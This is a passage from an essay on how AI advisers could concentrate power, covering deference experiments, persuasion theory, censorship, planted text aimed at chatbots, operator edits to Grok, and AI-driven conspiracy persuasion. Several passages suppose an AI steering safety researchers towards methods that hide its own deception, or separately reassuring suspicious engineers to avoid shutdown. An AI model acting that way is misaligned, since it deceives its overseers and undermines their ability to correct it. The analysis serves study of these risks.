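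Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people more careful. They consulted the AI less, followed it less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects people on ordinary questions. The rise in confidence is more relevant to power, because an official who feels sure has little reason to seek a second opinion.

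Doctors were harder to persuade in one experiment. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt∗innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports on 372 Danish family doctors who estimated the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equally informative quick test did. Family doctors see this infection constantly and have an established test for it, while Anthropic's analysts were new to the cooperative's problem. People may therefore defer most where they have the least experience. If so, they would be especially likely to defer to AI on unprecedented political decisions, including many about AI.

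### Attachment

People may also keep using an AI adviser because they have grown attached to it. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute described research that followed people over time, including a four-week study of attachment. People increasingly sought the AI's company while enjoying it less, which Gausen compared to addiction. Attachment was strongest when the AI made moderate rather than intense efforts to build a relationship.

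People who are attached to an AI adviser are less likely to leave when it stops serving them well, so competition does less to limit what its owner can do with it. But four weeks is too short to tell whether this attachment would survive a scandal about hidden bias, and people who seek an AI's company don't necessarily follow its advice on politics.

### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Experiments measure what an AI adviser can do when researchers set it up to mislead or take sides. To look for harm in ordinary use, Anthropic used an automated classifier to sort about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports how often the classifier found a severe risk of three kinds of harm.

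| Risk | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms, without asking questions, that a user's partner is manipulative | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted values | Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a confrontational message, which the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. If ChatGPT, which has more than 800 million weekly users, had the same rate of severe belief distortion, it would produce about 76,000 such conversations a day.

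Users mostly invited this by asking what to do or whether they were wrong, and they usually accepted the answer without objection. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, they treated Claude as an authority over them, sometimes calling it "Master" and asking permission for basic decisions. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more highly than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, and some of these users said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it stayed satisfied, perhaps because they never found out it was false.

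The classifier can compare topics, track changes over time and find cases worth examining closely. For example, risky conversations became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though Anthropic doesn't know why. The classifier can't detect what a user believed before the conversation or did after it, unless the user mentions it. It also can't show what the same person would have done without Claude, since there is no control group.

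False alarms can also inflate low rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe belief cases. The classifier could also miss the influence that matters most here. An agent that recommends one defensible option, as in the analysts' trial, produces a conversation that looks like good professional advice. A classifier could detect the bias only by comparing many conversations and finding that they all lean the same way.

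These harms don't concentrate power by themselves, because nobody was using Claude to steer these people. But they suggest that a small share of users would offer little resistance if someone tried. Far more users already ask for advice on their own values.

### When deference makes sense

Following a better-informed adviser is usually sensible. If an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its user answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent, then the AI is right 79% of the time when they disagree. The user does best by deferring unless she has a specific reason to doubt an answer. The people whose forecasts improved with an AI assistant are a real example.

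*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Ordinary AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted. The AI flattered users and offered more considerations in favour of what they already leaned towards, but the information in its advice generally outweighed the flattery.

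So the people in these experiments may have been reasonable to defer. An analyst with an hour to finish an unfamiliar task and two acceptable options loses little by taking the recommended one. But advice that is good on average can still give an adviser's owner power. Suppose the AI above gives self-serving advice on one question in a hundred and stays 90% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still at least 89.1%, so the user does far better by always deferring than by relying on her own judgment. Even if she could check every answer, she would need to check about 4,000 to distinguish 89.1% from 90% with reasonable confidence. If the one question in a hundred is whom to appoint as head of the army, the harm from bad advice could outweigh the benefit of good advice on the rest.

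The case for deference is also much stronger for facts than for aims. An AI may know better than a minister how many jobs a tariff will eliminate, but greater knowledge doesn't entitle it to decide whether those jobs matter more than cheaper food. A minister who defers only on the estimate still controls the decision, as long as the AI reports the estimate honestly.

People defer to AI on aims without noticing, because choices about aims often look technical. When the analysts decided how to weight the farms, they were partly deciding whose interests counted. Weighting by production makes results on large farms count for more in judging whether the programme has worked, while equal weighting counts each farmer the same. A cooperative's members might argue at length about which to use, but in the trial the agent usually settled it with a coin flip that none of the analysts knew about.

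### One adviser or several

Fifty analysts working alone would probably have disagreed about many of these choices, and comparing their reports would have shown that the evidence was open to interpretation. In Anthropic's trial, randomly assigning the agent's leans kept some of that variety, but ordinary use would remove it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, out of 32 possible combinations. If 50 governments commissioned separate studies from analysts who deferred to this agent, most would get the same conclusion, based on the same choices. They might easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

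Three independent advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong on only about one question in a thousand, while asking one adviser three times may leave the error rate at 10%. Consulting several AI systems falls somewhere between these cases, because rival companies train on much of the same text and may give their models similar leanings. Using systems from several companies still helps against a bias that one company added on purpose, since a hidden instruction at that company won't affect the others' advice. But users have to ask for a second opinion and take disagreement seriously.

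A shared adviser also lets whoever controls it influence many people at once. A slight bias in its advice might change few individual minds, but if most members of a committee consult the same assistant, that bias pushes their votes in the same direction. A company could do this with a single hidden instruction. An AI acting for itself would need to keep the same aim across many separate conversations, or its copies would need some way to coordinate.

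Such an AI would gain most if the people who oversee it deferred to it. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that if experts defer on judgement calls, AI leanings will settle decisions in AI safety research. A researcher who asks an AI agent how to measure whether a model is deceptive has to choose, as the analysts did, between several defensible methods, and the agent might favour the one least likely to expose its own deception.

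## Control over what people see and what they know others know

An adviser who chooses which evidence to gather can, without lying, steer even someone who reasons perfectly. A ruler who controls information can also keep people who all want him gone from finding out that they agree. Autocrats who rely on these methods tend to kill and jail fewer people than earlier dictators, but most still use some force. AI assistants could give their makers similar control, though in 2025 few people used them for news, and the known attempts to slant their answers were mostly clumsy.

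### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether anyone can benefit from persuading a person who updates her beliefs as probability theory requires and knows what the persuader wants. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. With no evidence, she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor investigates every case thoroughly, the judge convicts the guilty 30%.

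The prosecutor does better with a less thorough investigation, which he can design through his choice of witnesses and forensic tests. For every 100 defendants, the best design gives these results:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

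The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases, because the judge's beliefs across all cases must average the 30% she started with. If he raises her belief to 50% in a share q of cases and lowers it to zero in the rest, then q × 0.5 = 0.3, so q = 0.6. A judge who convicted only at 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants, since 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3. A high standard of proof therefore gives some protection even when the other side picks the evidence.

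The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would have been right about 70 defendants in 100 if she had acquitted everyone. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70. A thorough investigation would have let her judge all 100 correctly.

Unlike a newspaper, an AI assistant can select different evidence for different people. Suppose a government wants support for a project that has a 30% chance of working. Half of voters will support it if they think the chance is at least 50%, and the other half require at least 90%. The most effective single public report wins 33% support on average. If an assistant gives each half its own tailored report, average support rises to 47%, provided that people don't compare what they heard.

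### When selected evidence stops working

The law in the example requires the prosecutor to commit to an investigation in advance and disclose whatever it finds. If he could announce a verdict after looking at the evidence, he would always announce guilt, and the judge would learn to ignore him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that he would then never get a conviction.

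A persuader who can hide results but can't forge them is in a much stronger position than one who can also forge them. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies someone who gathers evidence privately and then decides what to disclose. He can do as well as if he had committed in advance to what he would disclose, provided that he can always run at least one test and that the other side has a response he would never prefer to the outcomes he is aiming for. For a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict, that response is acquittal. The judge is suspicious of silence and acquits if the prosecutor says nothing, so the prosecutor has a reason to disclose.

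*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* looks at sources that are honest only some of the time. In its example, a central bank sometimes publishes its real report and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and firms can't tell which they are reading. If the prosecutor can likewise replace the real report in up to three cases out of seven, he still gets convictions in 60% of cases, because he can make the real investigation more accurate to compensate. If he can replace it more often than that, the judge should ignore every report, and convictions drop to zero.

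The owner of a trusted assistant could similarly tamper with many of its answers before users had good reason to stop listening. Beyond that point, they would all stop at once. But this limit assumes that users know how often the owner tampers, and real users, like the analysts in Anthropic's trial, usually don't. A judge who wrongly believed that every investigation was thorough would convict anyone the prosecutor wanted convicted.

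A rival source of information can cancel the prosecutor's influence over the verdict. If the defence can order a conclusive test whenever the evidence points to guilt, convictions fall back to 30%. This protection works only if the rival has the evidence, wants to use it and can reach the judge.

### Knowing what others know

Suppose 1,000 officials all want a ruler gone. If 400 of them refuse his orders on the same day, he will fall and they will be safe, but if only ten refuse, they will go to prison. Each official guesses that only about 100 colleagues share her view, so they all obey.

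Now someone sends each official a private letter with an accurate poll showing that everyone opposes the ruler. Each official knows the truth but doesn't know whether the others got a letter or believed it, so refusing is still risky. If someone instead reads the poll aloud at a meeting they all attend, everyone knows that everyone heard it. This makes the poll *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The ruler can survive the letters more easily than the meeting, even though both give the officials the same poll results.

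The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on people's habit of hiding what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), each person weighs the rewards of publicly backing the stronger side against the discomfort of hiding their real view. As the opposition appears to grow, people lose less by backing it, and more of them join.

In a hypothetical group of ten people who dislike their government, Ann will protest whatever the others do. Bob and Carol will each join once two people are protesting, and the other seven each have a different threshold, from three protesters up to nine. Ann protests alone, and the government looks secure. Then the police arrest Bob's brother, and Bob becomes willing to join a single protester, so he joins Ann. Carol now sees two people and joins them, the next person sees three, and soon all ten are on the street, although only Bob's opinion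 of the government has changed.

This helps explain why revolutions surprise people who were well placed to foresee them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study described him as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini predicted victory in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution.

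A few months after Kuran's article appeared, communist governments across eastern Europe began to fall in much the same way. In Leipzig, East Germany, Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand within weeks. East Germany had a huge secret police, the Stasi, but the state's forces did not shoot on 9 October. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, so hidden discontent was probably not enough to bring down the regime while its rulers and their allies were willing to kill.

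An AI company with access to millions of private conversations could see much of what the people Kuran describes were hiding. If it shared this with a ruler, he would know how close his people were to revolt, while they would not. He could then make concessions or arrests in the right city at the right time. Predicting the exact moment of a revolt would still be hard, because the outcome in the example depends on how many companions Bob needs, and Bob may not know that himself.

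Assistants may also weaken common knowledge without anyone intending it. Someone who reads a story on a newspaper's front page knows that many others have read it too. Someone who gets the same facts from an assistant has received something more like the private letter. (If everyone used one assistant and knew that it gave everyone the same answer, its answers would work more like the meeting.)

An AI acting for itself could exploit the same weakness in its overseers. If five engineers each have a vague suspicion and each asks the AI whether colleagues have raised similar concerns, it could reassure each of them separately. If they had compared their suspicions, they might have had enough reason to shut it down. The engineers can avoid this by talking to each other directly, without the AI present.

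### More information can help the ruler

The economist Chris Edmond combined manipulation and coordination in one model in 2013. In the model, a regime falls if enough citizens attack it, and attacking is worthwhile only if the attack succeeds. Each citizen gets a slightly different, imperfect signal of the regime's strength, and the regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger in all of these signals.

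Citizens in the model know that regimes manipulate information, and they discount what they see. But they can't tell a strong regime from a weaker one that has spent heavily on looking strong. Regimes that are only just able to survive have the most reason to manipulate, because the weakest would fall anyway and the strongest have little need to pretend.

Edmond found that more information can help or hurt a regime, depending on the conditions. Radio and mass newspapers gave citizens more information, and it came from sources that were easy to control. Both changes helped the totalitarian governments of the early twentieth century. Social media also gave citizens more information, but from many sources that were harder to control, so the two changes worked against each other. AI assistants produce a vast amount of information too, and they resemble radio if a few companies run them and a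 government can pressure those companies, or social media if millions of people run open models on their own computers.

### What Chinese censors delete

If a ruler mainly fears coordination, his censors should remove calls to gather and leave insults alone. King, Pan and Roberts tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Their main sample came from the first half of 2011, and they analysed 127,283 randomly chosen posts on 85 topics, from the artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game.

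Censors were no more likely to delete posts that bitterly criticised the state, its leaders or its policies than other posts. They concentrated on posts about protests and other events that might lead to collective action. According to a digest of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, censors deleted about 80% of both critical and supportive posts about the government during such events, compared with about 10% on other topics.

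Researchers disagree about the motive. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation with the view that the Communist Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues collected their data before Xi Jinping became leader and left out Twitter-like services. Their method could not detect criticism that people were too afraid to write or that automatic filters blocked before it appeared. Chinese censors in 2011 probably tolerated more criticism than outsiders assumed, but this doesn't establish that they still do.

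Censorship on this scale took many people. Individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and the state had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. Most posts were read by people because keyword filters were easy to fool. For example, users mocked the official policy of a "harmonious society" by writing the Chinese phrase for "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmonious". A modern language model can recognise such jokes instantly. AI could therefore make censorship of this quality possible for governments that can't afford to hire so many people.

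The websites deleted material themselves because the government could fine them or shut them down if they didn't. Readers of a censored site saw no violence, but the system relied on the police.

### Uncensored news that few people read

Removing a block on information may do very little. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes an experiment that gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months. Nearly half never used them. Fewer than 5% of students who got only the tools used them to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published study.

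For four months, Chen and Yang encouraged some students to read blocked foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that paid small rewards. Those students' time on the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. By the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access. The students seem to have underestimated how useful the blocked news would be, and Chen and Yang take the results as evidence that fear had not been the main obstacle.

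Reading it changed their views. Compared with unexposed students, they reported 21.3% less trust in the government, expected slower economic growth, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. On a ranking that combined knowledge, beliefs and plans, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The change was real but limited, and the experiment measured students' political intentions more than their actions. University students in Beijing are also unusual, and less educated citizens might respond differently.

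The news spread slowly from person to person. If a student regularly read foreign news sites and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Using these results in a simple model, Chen and Yang concluded that censorship could survive even if many more students got free access. But in the model, if every student got both access and encouragement, enough would start reading to inform the whole student population.

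This weakens the common reply to worries about biased assistants, that people can always switch to another one. Someone who doesn't know what her assistant leaves out has no reason to look elsewhere. There is also some hope in the same experiment, because four months of newsletters and quizzes were enough to change what these students chose to read.

### Rulers who kill less

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent rulers stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. Its examples include Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Educated citizens with access to independent media tend to notice when such a ruler is incompetent, so he must buy their silence or censor them. Open violence would make him look less competent.

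To test whether violence had declined, the researchers collected data on rulers who came to power after 1945 and governed a non-democracy for at least five years.

| Share of rulers with | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in their worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
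| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Human-rights groups have become better at finding abuses, so the real decline may be larger than the one in the table. Control of information did not necessarily cause the decline. Guriev and Treisman also point to higher education, pressure from abroad and the end of the Cold War. Their count of killings stops in 2015.

One example is Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief to Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, who paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. When an aide suggested threatening to kill a television owner, Montesinos refused and had the man stripped of his citizenship instead. Peru restricted foreign ownership of the media, so the owner lost his station.

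But he lost it because the state could enforce its rules. The threat of arrest counts as force, and most of these rulers still depend on it. Nearly three-quarters of those who took power in the 2000s faced allegations of torture. In a later version of Guriev and Treisman's theory, *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), the ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite, or police to put down uprisings if the other methods fail.

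Some rulers have gone back to open repression. After a coup attempt in 2016, Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Treisman cited Vladimir Putin's early years as an example of ruling through information control rather than force, but said Putin had since become slightly more repressive. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia jailed hundreds of people for opposing the war.

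These cases are the closest historical precedents for the threat in this argument, but they only partly support premise 5. Managing information can help a ruler stay in office for many years with much less bloodshed. But these rulers already commanded police and courts, while an AI company, or an AI acting for itself, would start with neither. It would have to control information so well that it never needed force, or win over someone who already commanded police.

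### Operators who change a chatbot's answers

A company can change what its chatbot tells millions of people by editing a few lines of instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. That May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions.

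In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead. Earlier that week, Grok had praised Hitler after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and the company had to apologise.

The public learned of these incidents because the instructions leaked, the answers were absurd, or the owner announced what he was doing. A company that secretly trained a chatbot to leave out certain facts would be much harder to catch. Publishing the chatbot's instructions wouldn't reveal the omissions, because the bias would be in the model itself.

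Governments can also limit what AI systems say. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and in early 2025 the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they get no such warning from an answer that covers the economic reforms of the 1980s in detail and leaves out the killings of June 1989.

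Covertly slanting a chatbot's arguments seems to gain little, judging by the eight-week experiment on basic income. What Chinese censors delete suggests that an assistant could instead be used to keep people who already agree from gathering. It could do this without changing anyone's opinion, by never mentioning tomorrow's demonstration when someone asks what is happening in town. Experiments on persuasion would not detect this effect.

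### Text planted for chatbots to find

Outsiders can influence a chatbot too, by publishing material for it to learn from or to find when it searches the web. A network of pro-Russian websites known as Pravda published millions of articles in 2024 but had very few human readers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

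Later that year, researchers in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate, about 5%. They suggested that chatbots mostly relied on such sites when reliable ones had published little on the subject. NewsGuard had asked specifically about the network's false claims, so its figure is better evidence of how well planting them works on obscure topics than of what a typical user sees.

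Planted text also concentrates power less than an operator's control does, because anyone can publish it, rivals can publish the opposite, and the company that runs the chatbot can block the source. An outsider would gain a lasting advantage only by planting material that others could neither detect nor match.

### How many people one company reaches

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey in 48 countries and regions, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. These shares have probably risen since. Many more people see AI-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Google said in July 2025 that its AI summaries, which appear above ordinary search results, had more than 2 billion users a month.

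Google handles roughly nine in ten searches worldwide, although anyone can switch to another search engine in seconds. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested why people stay in an experiment reported in 2025. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, the share using Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. The students in Beijing had similarly ignored the alternative available to them until someone paid them to try it.

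The market for assistants is less concentrated so far, since several companies offer good ones and open models are only months behind. But assistants may become harder to leave than search engines. Someone whose assistant remembers five years of her projects, health problems and family arguments would lose that record by switching, unless the company let her transfer it.

The share of the audience a company needs depends on its goal. It might tip a very close election by swaying only a small fraction of voters, but hiding widespread anger at a government takes a much larger share. If 40% of people get their news from assistants and one company serves half of them, that company could withhold news of a protest from at most 20% of the population. Those people could still hear about it from neighbours or group chats, or see it themselves. To keep a country's discontent from becoming common knowledge,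 the company would need most other channels to stay silent too, which so far only governments with police have managed.

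## Whether AI helps truth more than deception

Premise 3 is that defenders cannot cancel the gains an attacker makes with AI. One way to test it is to assume that both sides have AI of similar quality and ask who benefits more. The *offence–defence balance* is whether the same effort achieves more for those who deceive or for those who detect and correct deception. In single conversations, AI has been about as good at spreading doubtful beliefs as at removing them. People are more likely to believe the truth when they can check claims and when they see corrections to the falsehoods they have heard. If both sides have comparable AI, defenders will probably find it easier to write a good correction than to get people to see it.

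### A pessimistic forecast and a hopeful one

In 2020, before chatbots became popular, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools might improve faster than the defences against them. These tools included chatbots, systems that choose what appears in people's feeds, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and suggest what to say next. He pointed out that the balance between attack and defence often shifts, as it has several times between weapons and armour. Propagandists used to learn slowly from noisy results, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations which remarks persuade which kinds of people.

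Kokotajlo thought that persuasion tools would improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that society's ability to work out what is true would decline modestly rather than collapse. He still considered this important, because a society that is worse at noticing problems in general is also worse at noticing problems with AI. He also expected fewer and stronger ideologies, because large movements have more money and data for building persuasion tools.

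The mechanism he stressed has mattered little so far. In the *Levers* experiments, giving a model information about the listener barely made it more persuasive, and learning from earlier conversations helped only modestly. A company with billions of conversations might learn much more, but nobody has published a test of that.

If every side had powerful tools for making arguments, the side with the truth might win more often. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use had not had that effect. Lukas Finnveden hopes developers can deliberately make this happen. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he calls the goal "asymmetric persuasion", meaning AI that is much better at persuading people of true things than false ones. He cites one early test in which models already seemed significantly better at persuading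 people of the truth.

Finnveden wants researchers to find out which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. For example, one team could make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and another could study whether the people it advises notice. He also points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI persuaded someone than whether it persuaded them of something true, so a developer can train for persuasion alone more easily than for honest persuasion. This favours deception, and it fits the finding that the most persuasive models tend to be less accurate.

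### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best evidence on asymmetric persuasion comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, and the early results favored truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would hardly change them.

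*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by removing features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI wanted to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning.

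If facts do the persuading, truth might have an advantage because more facts support it, though invented facts might persuade people just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true.

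| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI could lie, neither promoting the theories nor debunking them was consistently more effective. For both versions of GPT-4o that were free to invent evidence, the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, but Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini was better at debunking them.

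One difference that favours truth doesn't show up in the averages. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI's arguments for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while its arguments against a theory persuaded fewer people, but those people gave up their belief more fully.

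Participants did not seem to penalise the AI for misleading them. They rated the unsafeguarded model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found half-believable, so the debunking AI had to contradict them.

These results apply to undecided people. Someone who firmly rejects a theory might be much harder to persuade. The experiments also did not measure how long the false beliefs would last, because the researchers corrected them straight away.

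### Limiting the AI to accurate claims

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but left its success at debunking them about the same. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%.

Some of the drop came from the model not really trying in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points across these conversations. In the rest, the model was still only 64% as persuasive as when it could lie. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment separately, but the drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

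GPT-5.2 behaved in a similar way without such an instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it tried to in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build a capable model that favours truth, although the other three leading models mostly promoted the theory when told to.

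Safeguards help less against a determined attacker, who would pick a model that obeys. Companies have published the weights of many capable models, and anyone with modest skill can train the safeguards out of them. When both sides have comparable AI, the unsafeguarded GPT-4o better shows what an attacker can do. Safeguards matter more for the operator of a popular assistant, whose staff or users might notice if it suddenly began to mislead people.

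### Correcting people afterwards

After the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to almost six points below its level before the first conversation. With the standard model, it fell by 15 points, to about three points below that level.

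The correcting AI was GPT-4o, which was no more advanced than the models that had misled people. Its corrections undid false persuasion but not true persuasion. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory did not return to their old beliefs after talking to GPT-4o. This is the experiments' strongest evidence against premise 3, because it suggests that a defender with equal AI can undo the damage.

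But the correction had advantages a real defender would seldom have. It came within minutes, it reached everyone, and the second AI had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the hidden instructions. The researchers also admitted the deception. A propagandist would keep denying it, and a newspaper correcting a false story often doesn't know who heard it or in what form.

### What tips the balance

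**Making and checking claims.** Before AI, deception had the advantage because inventing a claim took seconds and refuting it could take hours. AI speeds up both, but it probably helps checkers more when the evidence is public. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI made about 35 claims in a typical conversation, which would take a fact-checker more than 17 hours to check at half an hour each. The researchers had an AI with web access rate 95,707 claims, which at the same pace would have taken the fact-checker about 24 years of full-time work.

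Claims remain hard to check when no evidence is available. An AI can write a convincing account of an unrecorded meeting, and another AI has nothing to compare it with. Forethought warns that in areas like this, AI could produce huge amounts of plausible but wrong material without helping anyone sort it. A reader of Forethought's article replied that most of the work of finding the truth is clerical, such as tracing a claim to its source and looking for the best counterarguments, and that AI will make it practical to do far more of this work. Both can be right, since AI can trace a claim about a published budget to its source but may find no record of a secret deal.

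Deceivers have the advantage of going first. They choose the subject and the timing, and defenders can't respond until they notice the deception. This favours deception most when a decision is imminent and hard to reverse. A false story released the night before an election needs to be believed for only a day. AI can help defenders spot and answer the story within minutes, but some people will still vote without seeing the answer. Defenders can sometimes go first, for example by warning voters about a forgery they expect.

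The first popular AI adviser would also have an advantage, whether or not it was honest. Forethought worries that people might keep trusting an early, flawed adviser after better ones appear. It adds that societies have usually adapted to new forms of deception at human speed, while AI may change what people read and hear much faster.

An AI can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. This favours deception, because a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will find nothing wrong. The standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Defenders have to supply the missing context, which requires knowing the subject as well as the claims. AI is good at this when the missing facts are public. At least in these experiments, selection was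 also weaker than lying, since the model that had to be accurate was much less persuasive.

**Reputation.** If people stopped listening to advisers who had misled them, deception would gradually lose its effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one condition the AI argued for the right answer in every early conversation, and in another it always argued for the wrong one.

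When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reputation therefore helps truth when the outcome soon becomes known, as with next week's weather or a football match, but does little on questions like whether a war was necessary. Participants also started out trusting. With feedback, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. The first experiment's analysis covered only 123 students, and five short conversations may be a poor guide to an assistant that someone has used for years.

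Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the right answer gave a direct advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Knowledge may therefore protect people better than the ability to recognise a bad argument does.

A provenance record shows who made a file and how it has changed since. For example, a camera can attach a digital signature to each photograph so that anyone can detect later edits. Forethought thinks that this kind of technology inherently favours defenders, because the records are hard to fake. But they don't show whether a photographer staged the scene or whether a signed statement is true. They could also hurt honest people who lack them. If viewers come to expect a signature, a ruler can dismiss a genuine video of police violence because the protester's old phone couldn't sign it.

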